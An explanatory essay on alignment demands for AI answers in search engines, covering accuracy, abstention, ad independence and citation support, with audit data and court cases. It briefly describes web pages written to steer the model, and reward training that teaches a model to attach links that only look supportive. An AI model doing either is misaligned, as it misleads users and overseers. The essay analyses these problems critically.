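# How building a chat model into a search engine changes what it must be aligned to do

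## How an AI answer in search is made and what is new about it

An AI answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a search query, either on the results page or in a chat window attached to the search engine. Microsoft and Google both released such answers to the public in 2023. The most widely seen are Google's AI Overviews, which appear by default above the ordinary results for some queries. Google also runs AI Mode, a conversational form of search that users choose to open. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users.

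Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and rely on them intend. For language models, much of that effort has gone into chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which people open on purpose. A search engine puts a similar model in front of people who may only have wanted links. It also feeds the model web pages that strangers wrote, and it earns its money from advertisers.

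### From query to answer

When someone searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's guide for website owners, Google's software decides whether to show an AI answer before a model writes one. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an Overview should appear where it adds something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in its quality. Google tries to keep Overviews away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics and may withhold them on breaking news. It also limits them on "data voids", searches for which the web holds little good material. Showing no AI answer, or declining to give one, is called abstention.

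Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders have to measure them. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) issued 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. Queries worded as questions triggered an Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all other queries. The rate was 84.3% for questions beginning with "how", so the lawn query would very probably get an Overview.

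The 13.7% is a poor guide to searching in general because over half of the trending queries concerned sport. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. These were full questions, with a median length of 31 words, from a benchmark OpenAI built to test medical advice. In the spring sample, only 26.6% of trending health queries triggered an Overview. People who type whole sentences into a search box therefore see far more AI answers than people who type keywords, and Xu and colleagues suspect that less experienced searchers are more likely to type whole sentences.

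Next the system fetches pages by searching Google's ordinary index for the user's query and for several related queries that the model generates, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". Google calls this query fan-out. *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, from the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable, relays an account in which the old retrieval and ranking systems do all of this work and the AI feature is built on top of them.

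The resulting pages still differ considerably from those an ordinary search would list. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews did not appear in the first page of results for the same query. In the health sample, Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. Fan-out alone could explain some of this difference, since a page about herbicides may rank high for "best herbicides for lawns" but low for the question the user typed.

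A large language model writes the answer. It is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Google uses a customised version of its Gemini model. Prediction alone makes a poor assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question can be another question, a joke or a falsehood. Developers therefore add post-training, a later stage in which they teach the model how to behave, often using ratings that people or other programs give to its outputs. The company that deploys the model in a product, called the operator, can steer it further with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. An operator might use it to set the length of answers or to rule out opinions on elections.

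A model using only its training would answer the lawn question from patterns it had learned, without a source page to cite. Search companies instead use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system places text from the fetched pages in the model's input, next to the query, and the model writes its answer from that material. The answer can then cover events after the model's training, and the reader can check it against the pages. However, the method doesn't force the model to use only what the pages say. Nelson Liu, who led an early audit of such systems, told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that it was unclear how often models relied on the retrieved text and how often they generated their own content.

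Google has tried to train against this in AI Mode using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens rewarded behaviour. It rewarded statements that were likely to be accurate and also supported by the model's inputs. Accuracy and support are separate targets, because an answer can repeat and cite a gardening page that recommends the wrong herbicide, or give a correct tip that no cited page contains.

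The answer usually comes with links. Overviews in the spring sample carried between 1 and 32 references, with a median of 8, while 327 of the 3,481 health Overviews carried none. Running the same query again may return different text and links. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent identical sets of queries to three AI search products, sometimes only ten minutes apart, and found that the cited sources changed from run to run although the pages had hardly changed. Answers can vary because models generate text partly at random and retrieval can return different candidates each time. An auditor checking what Google tells people about weeds therefore has no single text to inspect.

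Ads come from a separate system. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* describes an auction whose winners appear above, below or inside the Overview. To appear inside, an ad must suit both the query and the text of the Overview. Google's example is a person who asks why their pool is green and how to clean it. The Overview suggests vacuuming out the debris, and the ad system then shows ads for pool vacuums. By the same logic, an Overview that recommended weedkiller could carry ads for it, while one that recommended pulling weeds by hand would give advertisers less to sell. As Google describes the process, the ad system uses the answer, but the answer does not draw on the ads. Some wordings could still earn Google more than others, and Google also trains the model.

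### Five changes and the demands they create

An alignment demand is a requirement on how a model behaves, not how capable it is, that follows from where people use it and who those people are. Developers commonly sum up the demands on a stand-alone chat assistant as being helpful, honest and harmless. It should do well what the user asks, not assert what it has reason to think false, and refuse to help with serious harm. These demands also apply in search, but the formula suits a person who chose to open an assistant and knows that a machine is answering. Someone using a search engine may not have chosen to use an assistant, and may not know that a machine wrote the answer.

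Search engines show the AI answer by default, and Xu and colleagues point out that many people may not realise a machine wrote it. When Google introduced AI Mode in March 2025, it conceded that the product would not always get things right, and gave this as the reason for limiting it to people who had opted in and clicked. An AI Overview reaches people who did neither, so the operator cannot assume they have accepted a risk of error. The answer must therefore be accurate or not appear.

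The number of people in this position has grown fast. Google counted more than a billion users of Overviews in March 2025, and Pichai put the figure at 2.5 billion in May 2026. By then AI Mode had also passed a billion monthly users. Google's stand-alone chat assistant, the Gemini app, reached a billion in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. These are all Google's own counts of "active" users, and a person can become an active user of Overviews just by typing a query that happens to trigger an answer. The users include children. *Google Search*, a product review by the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, cites the group's 2026 survey, in which 75% of American teens and tweens used AI answers in search results.

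An AI answer also replaces a list of sources with a single text. Previously, Google chose which pages to rank, and the user chose which to read and believe. Agnoli and colleagues write that an Overview shifts much of that selecting and judging from the user to Gemini. When sources disagree, the model must now decide which views to include and how much space to give each, so it needs to be neutral. Google says it designed AI Mode to avoid taking a position on disputed topics. It also admits that answers may lean the way most of the web leans, and that asking why an iguana is a good pet may produce a different answer from asking why it isn't.

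The model also reads live web pages, which their owners can change at any time, whereas a developer can filter training data before training begins. The four sites that Overviews cited most often in the spring sample were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram, all places where members of the public post or edit. Google already tells site owners in its guide that mass-producing pages to manipulate AI answers breaks its spam policy, and it has adapted its spam filters to Overviews. The model still has to use what it reads as evidence without letting whoever wrote a page dictate the answer.

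Advertisers fund search, and searchers pay nothing. When a subscriber who dislikes a chatbot's answers stops paying, the company loses revenue directly. In search, an advertiser may profit from an answer that serves the searcher badly. This creates a demand for answer independence, the promise that advertisers' payments do not alter the AI answer itself.

Finally, users bring to the AI answer the trust they formed in the search engine over two decades of following ranked links to pages they could judge for themselves. The model has no such record. In May 2024, soon after Overviews launched in the United States, people shared odd and false ones on social media, and Google (2024) responded by acknowledging that people trust its search engine to provide accurate information. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research finding that users who get an Overview also click fewer links and rarely compare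 it with its sources. A link makes a sentence look researched even if nobody opens it, so the linked page needs to support every claim it is cited for.

| What search changes | Alignment demand | A failure on the lawn query |
|---|---|---|
| People meet the answer by default | Be accurate, or abstain | The answer recommends a weedkiller that also kills grass |
| One text replaces a list of sources | Stay neutral where sources disagree | Herbicides appear as the only sensible method |
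| The model reads live pages that others control | Resist pages written to steer it | A seller's page gets its own product named as the best |
| Advertisers pay for the product | Keep the answer independent of payment | Products crowd out hand-weeding because products bring ads |
| Users bring trust that a search engine earned | Make only claims that the cited pages support | A link sits beside advice that the linked page does not contain |

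### Users, operators, advertisers and publishers

A conversation with a subscription chatbot involves mainly a user and an operator. Search adds advertisers and publishers, and the interests of these four parties conflict in several ways. The user wants a correct answer quickly, the advertiser wants a sale, and publishers, who own the pages the model uses, want visits. Some publishers also want the answer to recommend what they sell. Google, as operator, needs the user to come back, the advertiser to keep bidding and the publisher to keep writing. It also developed the model, runs the index and sells the ads, so it settles most conflicts among the others.

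Google and publishers are already in conflict over AI Overviews. In a randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. At least half of the pages that Overviews cited carried display advertising, which earns money only when people visit, while Google's own ads continued to appear beside the Overviews. Until mid-2026, a publisher could keep its pages out of Overviews only through controls that also affected its ordinary search listings. PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, reported that Google began testing a separate switch in June 2026, after a requirement from Britain's competition regulator. The switch covers a whole site, and sites are included by default.

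### Chat assistants that search the web

One can object that all this is temporary, because chat assistants and search engines are becoming more alike. ChatGPT and Perplexity now search the web and cite pages, which is why Sielinski could test them alongside Gemini as the same kind of product, and some chat assistants show ads. Search has also become more like chat. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, and users can ask follow-up questions there. By July 2026, Google had combined Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, as Pichai (2026) announced in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

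The objection is right about much of the list. Any assistant that browses has to withstand manipulated pages and cite its sources faithfully, and any assistant that sells ads has to keep them out of its advice. These demands have spread from search to chat and are no weaker for it. Default exposure and borrowed trust have spread much less. A person who distrusts chatbots can decline to open one, but avoiding Overviews takes deliberate effort or a different search engine. Google's merger may extend the default, because someone who typed a query and never chose a chatbot can now pass from the results page into a conversation with one.

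## Factual accuracy when answers are shown by default

An AI answer is accurate if its claims are true, whether or not the page it cites supports them. In May 2024, when people asked Google how many rocks they should eat, an AI Overview recommended eating some and linked to the page the advice came from. That page had reprinted a joke, so the answer was false even though its source supported it.

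### Why the same error rate matters more in search

The number of times an AI search product misleads someone is roughly a product of four quantities:

*searches × share of searches that show an AI answer × share of those answers that are wrong × share of readers who believe a wrong one*

A better model mainly lowers the error rate. How often people see the model's answers depends heavily on where the company puts it, and in search they see them very often. Google counts more than 5 trillion searches a year and shows AI Overviews by default.

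Readers also have little to help them decide which answers to doubt. A wrong Overview is as fluent as a right one and usually has links too. Google prints the same notice under all of them, "AI responses may include mistakes", which doesn't help readers identify the wrong ones. Readers could follow the links, but few do. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) cites Pew Research Center data from July 2025 in which people who saw an Overview clicked a link inside it on only 1% of visits. Checking every answer would take most of the time that the Overviews save.

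Ordinary search results also mislead people, since plenty of web pages are wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* makes the fair point that Overviews should be judged by whether users end up with more correct information than they would have had without them. An Overview can show much the same mistake to everyone who asks, whereas ten links send readers to pages with different mistakes. But Google can also correct an Overview's mistake for everyone at once, which nobody can do across ten separate websites.

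### The wrong answers of May 2024

Within about two weeks of Overviews launching in the United States, people were sharing answers that recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. They also shared one, recounted by Gizmodo, that said parachutes are useless. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the errors in a company post, *AI Overviews*.

In the post, Google attributed the rocks answer to a data void. Almost nobody had searched for the question before, and few serious pages discussed it, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its site. The glue answer came from a joke on a discussion forum. In a few other cases, the model had misread a page. Google also said that many of the most alarming screenshots, including ones about smoking while pregnant, were fake.

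This explanation is believable, but it means the design has a weakness. Google had built Overviews to show only information that top web results backed up, and argued that they therefore rarely made things up. But a system built that way will repeat whatever the top results contain, including a joke if that is the only page on the subject.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited satire, restricted the use of user-written material such as forum posts where it could mislead, and tightened the conditions for showing an Overview on health questions and wherever Overviews had proved less helpful. Several of these changes make the system answer less often without improving how well it interprets text. Google also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview, but that figure covers harmful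 or obscene material and doesn't measure how many answers were false.

User-written pages were still cited often in a test in early 2026, with Facebook the second most cited source and Reddit the fourth. A satire filter also does not catch falsehoods that people publish in earnest. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) presents Australian research on that problem from September 2026.

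### The Oumi test

The New York Times commissioned that test from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, and published the results in April 2026. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers, and ran 4,326 searches in each of two rounds. Oumi dates the rounds to late 2025 and early 2026, and press reports give the months as October and February. Between the rounds, Google moved Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder, Google was probably running Flash, a less capable version of Gemini 3.

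Oumi's software searched Google for each question, captured the Overview and collected the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the Overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

Google's Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. But they became harder to check, because the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40% (Oumi's own figure for February is 39%).

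Some of the errors came from misreading a good source. In one Overview, Google cited the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said it found no record of his induction. Google also found the right tourism page for a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river. Oumi graded only the fact each question asked for, so an answer marked correct could still contain other errors. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an answer that gave Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date of death wrong.

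Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and its questions don't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has fact-checked answers to about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of each other on the two sets. But 3 points would be a third of a 9% error rate, which makes the small gap less reassuring.

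The objection that SimpleQA's questions are unrealistic is stronger. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary screening, and intended them for models without internet access. Typical factual searches may well be easier. But every SimpleQA question is supposed to have one short, undisputed answer, and a parent asking about a rash or a tenant asking about a deposit often needs something that no answer key contains. The error rate on everyday searches could therefore be lower or higher than 9%.

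The AI judges add some uncertainty, since Oumi checked only a small sample of their judgments by hand. Oumi also analysed only Overviews whose cited passages it could locate. The change between rounds is more reliable than either round's result because Oumi compared the two models on the same queries, but Google may have changed other things besides the model during those months.

The 91% figure is also from February 2026. Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points below Gemini 3's in one independent index, according to The Decoder. Chandler reports that in Google's own testing, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information on 28% of queries but did better when combined with search.

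### From an error rate to errors per hour

Journalists used the test to estimate the number of wrong answers. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 10% of that is 57 million, the figure TechSpot published. Reaching that figure requires assuming that every search shows an Overview.

Estimates of the real share of queries that show AI Overviews vary widely. Xu and colleagues' 13.7% comes from trending queries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports about 18%, based on a panel's recorded browsing. Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) reports the highest of these measurements, about 42%, among more than 1,000 American desktop users tracked in January and February 2026. Chandler assumed 50%.

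| Share of searches with an Overview | Where the share comes from | Error rate | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending queries | 9% | 7 million |
| 18% | *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, browsing panel | 9% | 9 million |
| 42% | Agarwal and Sen, desktop users | 9% | 22 million |
| 50% | Chandler, assumption | 9% | 26 million |
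| 100% | TechSpot, implied | 10% | 57 million |

Each of these figures is an estimate made by multiplying an error rate on hard trivia by a display rate from a different set of queries and by a search volume that is a rounded minimum. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) traces that volume to internal Google data from January 2025. The calculation also gives a wrong museum date the same weight as a wrong drug dose.

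Measuring the accuracy of Overviews properly would mean taking a random sample of actual searches and having people check the Overviews that appeared. Google has the logs to do this. In 2024 it said its tests had found Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, which are passages it takes from single web pages and shows near the top of the results. It didn't give an accuracy rate for either.

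I would still trust the order of magnitude, though not the exact figures.

Even at the lowest display rate in the table, at least a million wrong Overviews appear every hour unless fewer than about 1.3% are wrong.

### Health and news

An audit from April 2025 seems to weaken Google's comparison with featured snippets. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) put 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy to Google. An Overview appeared for 84% of them. On about a third of the 322 results pages that showed both an Overview and a snippet, the two were inconsistent.

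Few of the conflicts were direct contradictions, such as "safe" versus "unsafe", which appeared on 1.8% of the pages. On 18.7% the numbers didn't match, and on 11.8% the answers differed in other ways, for example in how serious a risk was or at what age advice applied. Questions beginning with "when" did worst, with mismatched numbers in 57.4% of pairs. People who read only the text Google highlights would have seen more conflict, because the highlighted parts disagreed in 40.7% of pairs.

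Hu and colleagues did not check the answers against a medical reference, so the inconsistency they found is not an error rate. Two sources can give different age ranges without either being badly wrong. But when one display calls a food safe and the other calls it dangerous, at least one of them is misleading a pregnant reader. Only 11% of the Overviews suggested consulting a medical professional. Agnoli and colleagues audited a broader set of health questions in September 2026.

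The best-known tests of news answers also date from 2025. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites work by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that AI search engines cited incorrect news sources 60% of the time, and that xAI's chatbot Grok did so 94% of the time. The test measured attribution, so a tool could fail it without misstating the news. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a wider study, in which journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the news answers they graded from four chat assistants.

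These results are out of date because they come from assistants running 2025 models, and Oumi's two rounds show how much accuracy can change in four months. They are also weak evidence about Overviews, which Google tries not to show for hard news.

### When to show no answer

Abstention prevents errors, but it also takes correct answers away from people who would have used them. A simple rule can weigh the two. Let *t* be the time an AI answer saves compared with reading links, and *H* the cost to the user of ending up with a false belief, in the same units. The answer is worth showing when

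*t > (error rate with the answer − error rate with links alone) × H*

Suppose showing an answer saves a user one minute, but 9% of users end up wrong, compared with 5% if they had used links. The extra risk is 4 percentage points. For someone settling a bet about when a museum opened, a mistake might be as bad as losing five minutes. The expected loss is 0.2 minutes, which is less than the minute saved, so Google should show the answer. For a parent looking up a baby's dose of fever medicine, suppose a mistake is as bad as losing a week, or about 10,000 minutes. The expected loss is 400 minutes, so showing only links is much better.

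If 12% of parents reading links would get the dose wrong, the AI answer becomes the safer choice, and the high stakes strengthen the case for showing it. Whether to show an AI answer to a serious question therefore depends almost entirely on how it compares with what people would find for themselves. Oumi did not test that comparison, which requires more than an accuracy score for Overviews.

The rule also has to work query by query, because an average error rate can hide large differences in risk. If a system wrongly answers 16 of 800 easy queries and 74 of 200 hard ones, its overall error rate is 9%. Withholding answers to the hard queries cuts the error rate among the answers shown to 2%, but also removes 126 correct answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the hard queries are about and whether the system can recognise them in advance.

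Google's system has some ability to withhold weak answers. Hu and colleagues found 157 Overviews, about 11% of all those generated, that were in the results page's code but hidden from the user. Of the hidden Overviews, 16% had low relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. When a snippet also appeared, the hidden Overviews agreed with it only 31% of the time, compared with 67% for the visible ones. So the filter was catching weaker answers, but it still let through a good deal of conflicting advice.

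Even when the Overview is hidden, the page may still show a featured snippet as well as plain links. In the same audit, snippets were highly relevant less often than Overviews and drew more on business and shopping sites.

Data voids are the easiest case for abstention. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a test in which someone asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. Perplexity and the Arc search engine produced confident accounts of it, with graphs and worthless references. Declining to describe the theory would have withheld no correct information, and a short statement that no such theory could be found would have served the user better than an invention or a page of loosely related links.

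Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives the best evidence of how much people lose when Overviews disappear. For two weeks, a browser extension removed Overviews for a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. This group clicked more ordinary links but did not search more often, and in a survey afterwards they rated the ease of finding information and the quality of results about the same as the control group did. Google had claimed in 2024, based on unpublished user feedback, that Overviews made users more satisfied.

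The experiment suggests that *t* is small on average, which under the rule favours withholding answers more often, but it does not show that *t* is small for every query. The extra clicks took some effort, even if people didn't mind it, and satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people got the right answer.

### Liability for false answers

The user bears most of *H*, while the operator decides whether to show the answer. Courts have begun to shift some of *H* to the operator. On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich I held Google directly responsible for false statements about two publishers in an Overview, and granted an injunction. The Overview had confused the publishers with other companies and linked them to scams. According to UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, the false summary appeared when users followed Google's autocomplete suggestion and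 added "scam" to the publishers' names.

Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly, but the judges disagreed. As Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW, they called the Overview "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content" and found that nothing in it warned readers that it might be unreliable. This is a realistic view of how people read Overviews, since they rarely click the links. It also means that a claim in an Overview is still Google's, even when it cites a source.

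The decision is limited because it came from preliminary proceedings under German law and covers specific statements, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. Google said it would appeal.

In July 2026, a US court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements that Google's AI generated, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether Google is liable.

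Both disputes involve people or companies objecting to falsehoods about themselves. Neither settles what happens when a reader follows a false medical answer and is harmed, so the legal pressure is stronger for some kinds of Overview error than for others. Google now has a stronger reason to withhold answers when someone searches for a company's name and "scam". Withholding them protects honest firms from mistakes like the one in Munich, but it could also hide accurate warnings about dishonest firms.

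## Whether the cited pages support the answer

An AI answer is supported if the cited pages back its claims, whether or not those pages are right. A claim can therefore be false even if it is supported, or true without support.

| | The cited page backs the claim | The cited page does not back the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, with a link to a report of the award | Pasta takes longer to cook on a mountain, with a link to a recipe that never mentions altitude |
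| False | People should eat some rocks, with a link to a site that reprinted a joke | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, with a link to a page describing a flyby |

Xu and colleagues collected the Coogler and Artemis claims from real Overviews. The rocks answer is the one from May 2024, and the pasta example is hypothetical. A reader who opens the link can confirm the Coogler claim and catch the Artemis error. With the pasta claim, opening the link only gives the reader reason to doubt something true. The rocks page appears to confirm the answer, so opening it makes matters worse unless the reader spots the joke. Checking a link can reveal that the model misreported its source, but it helps much less when the source itself is wrong.

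Auditors often measure support because it is easier to judge than truth. A careful reader can check whether a page contains a medical claim, even when it would take a doctor to judge whether the claim is true.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two common measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

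Here is an invented answer to the question "can I compost orange peel?", with five links to pages A to E.

| Sentence in the answer | What the linked pages contain | Fully supported? | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange peel can go on a compost heap. | A confirms this; B is about growing orange trees | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It rots in about six months and adds nitrogen. | C gives the six months; D mentions the nitrogen | Yes, by C and D together | 2 of 2 |
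| Worms never eat it. | E describes worms eating it once it is soft | No | 0 of 1 |
| Chopped peel rots faster. | No link, although E happens to contain this fact | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five links do their job, so precision is 60%.

An operator could raise either number alone without helping anyone. Attaching all five links to every sentence would raise recall, but most of the links would be useless. Keeping only the link to page A would raise precision to 100% but cut recall to 25%.

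### How models learn to write from sources

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, in which OpenAI researchers gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question and part of a page, and issued a command such as running a Bing search, following a link or quoting a passage. The software saved each quoted passage as a reference. When the browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved passages.

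The model first learned by imitating about 6,000 examples of people using the browser to answer questions. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers and picked the better one in each. OpenAI used most of these verdicts to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

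*1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))*

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

The references were there so that raters could check an answer against the quoted passages instead of researching the topic themselves. The raters' instructions stressed trustworthy support, but OpenAI trained only on their overall verdict. Bad support therefore counted against the model only when a rater noticed it and cared enough to choose the other answer. The raters also worked from passages the model had picked, which could leave out contrary evidence elsewhere on the page.

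*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that used a simpler procedure, closer to how AI search works now. The model wrote a search query, software sent it to Google and pasted fragments of the results into the conversation, and the model wrote a reply. The interface could then show the user the same fragments the model had been given as evidence, but the reply might still not follow from them.

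Human ratings can also teach a model to produce citations that only look right. Suppose a rater compares a fluent answer whose link does not support it with a plainer answer whose link does. A rater who leaves the links closed picks the fluent answer 70% of the time, and one who opens them picks it 10% of the time. If raters open the links in a share *c* of comparisons, the fluent answer wins

*70% − 60% × c*

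of the time. Unless raters check more than a third of their comparisons, the fluent answer wins most of them. The reward model then learns to score answers like it more highly, and the language model learns to write them. It keeps adding links, because links make an answer look researched, but has little reason to make them fit.

Those percentages are invented, but Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real products. Before checking an answer's citations, their raters scored how useful the answer seemed. YouChat scored highest for usefulness (4.62 out of 5) and lowest for citation precision (63.6%), while Bing Chat scored lowest for usefulness (4.34) and highest for precision (89.5%). Across all four audited products, the correlation between usefulness and precision was −0.96.

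Four products are very few for a correlation, and the raters had a decent reason to give Bing Chat lower scores. It often copied text from its sources, and copied text is guaranteed to be supported but may not answer the question. For example, it copied well-cited statements about biological evolution when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Even so, a developer who trained on usefulness scores alone would have pushed Bing Chat towards answering more like YouChat. Google's separate reward for supported statements in AI Mode is a sensible response to this problem, though it can only work as well as the method used to judge support.

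### From the 2023 audit to AI Overviews

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of the four products in February and March 2023 and had 34 people check the answers. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%. YouChat's recall was 11.1%, while the other three products averaged 65%. Recall was also higher for old Google queries with a short factual answer (63.4%) than for essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford (44.3%). When a search turns up no page that answers the question directly, the model tends to make statements that no page supports.

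Those products are long out of date. Xu and colleagues ran a much larger check on Google's Overviews from their 55,393 trending queries. They used a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, to split each Overview into single facts, about 13 on average, and then compare each fact with the text of every page the Overview cited.

Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0%, Grok found nothing relevant on any cited page. For example, one Overview named a ticket seller for the Coachella festival that none of its sources mentioned. The other 4.1% conflicted with the sources. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of claims, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. The failures were spread across most Overviews. Only 41.9% had support for every claim, but just 2.7% had support for fewer than half.

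The 11.0% is probably too high for the queries in this sample. Xu and colleagues did not collect posts from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, so they counted a claim as unsupported if only such a post backed it. If these posts backed every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages also changed before the researchers collected them. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, only 48% of claims matched their sources, largely because the forecasts had changed.

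Poor sources do not seem to be the main cause. Cited domains missing from the first page of ordinary results were slightly more credible than those on it, on a scale built from expert and public ratings of news sites. Overall, the sources Overviews cited were more credible on average than the first-page results, but not more than the top three.

Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and support are largely independent, which would mean that Google cannot fix unsupported claims just by choosing better pages. This is plausible, since a model can add an invented detail to a summary of an excellent article. But they don't give a correlation coefficient, and the two seem somewhat connected in their category figures. Science scored high on both credibility and support. Shopping scored low on credibility, and it had the lowest support rate of any category except climate once the researchers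 excluded queries about fast-changing information.

Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result from their medical questions in September 2026. They treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and used Oumi's HallOumi program to compare it with only the pages cited at that spot. By this measure, 47.1% of the 12,175 statements they could check were supported.

Two people judged 100 of the statements by hand. HallOumi had recognised 76.1% of the statements that they considered supported, and 90.9% of those that they considered unsupported. It missed real support more often than it saw support that wasn't there, so the true rate should be higher than 47.1%. A standard correction gives

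*(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567*

or 56.7%. With only 100 hand-checked statements, the uncertainty runs from 45% to 69%. Another 20.8% of everything in the Overviews consisted of factual statements with no citation at all.

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited contained that instruction.

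Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grade the Overviews using rubrics in which physicians had listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), and they recommended care with the right urgency in 94.9% of emergencies. But where physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Overviews contained one.

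An Overview's support rate was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy score (a correlation of 0.01), and Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations, though they cannot distinguish between them with their data: the cited pages may be out of date, Gemini may answer mainly from its training, or the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards.

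The scoring rubrics may also explain much of the weak link between citation support and accuracy. Of the accuracy points that Overviews lost, 89% were for omissions. An answer can have a source for every sentence and still omit an important warning, so good support could prevent false statements and barely change the scores. Even if that is the explanation, patients can't use citations to pick out the better answers.

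More research time does not reliably solve the problem either. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine AI search products and modes in August 2025, including several "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report. The share of relevant statements that no listed source backed ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. Citation accuracy, their version of precision, was 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode but 31.4% for its ordinary web search. YouChat's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left two-thirds of them uncited, and three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support.

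The 97.5% figure looks doubtful. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate, and any statement with an accurate citation has a source that supports it. Both figures can be right only if nearly all of these supported statements were irrelevant to the question.

### Why the rates differ

The audits disagree even about the same product and subject. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims in Overviews. Less than six months later, Agnoli and colleagues estimated the share at 56.7%.

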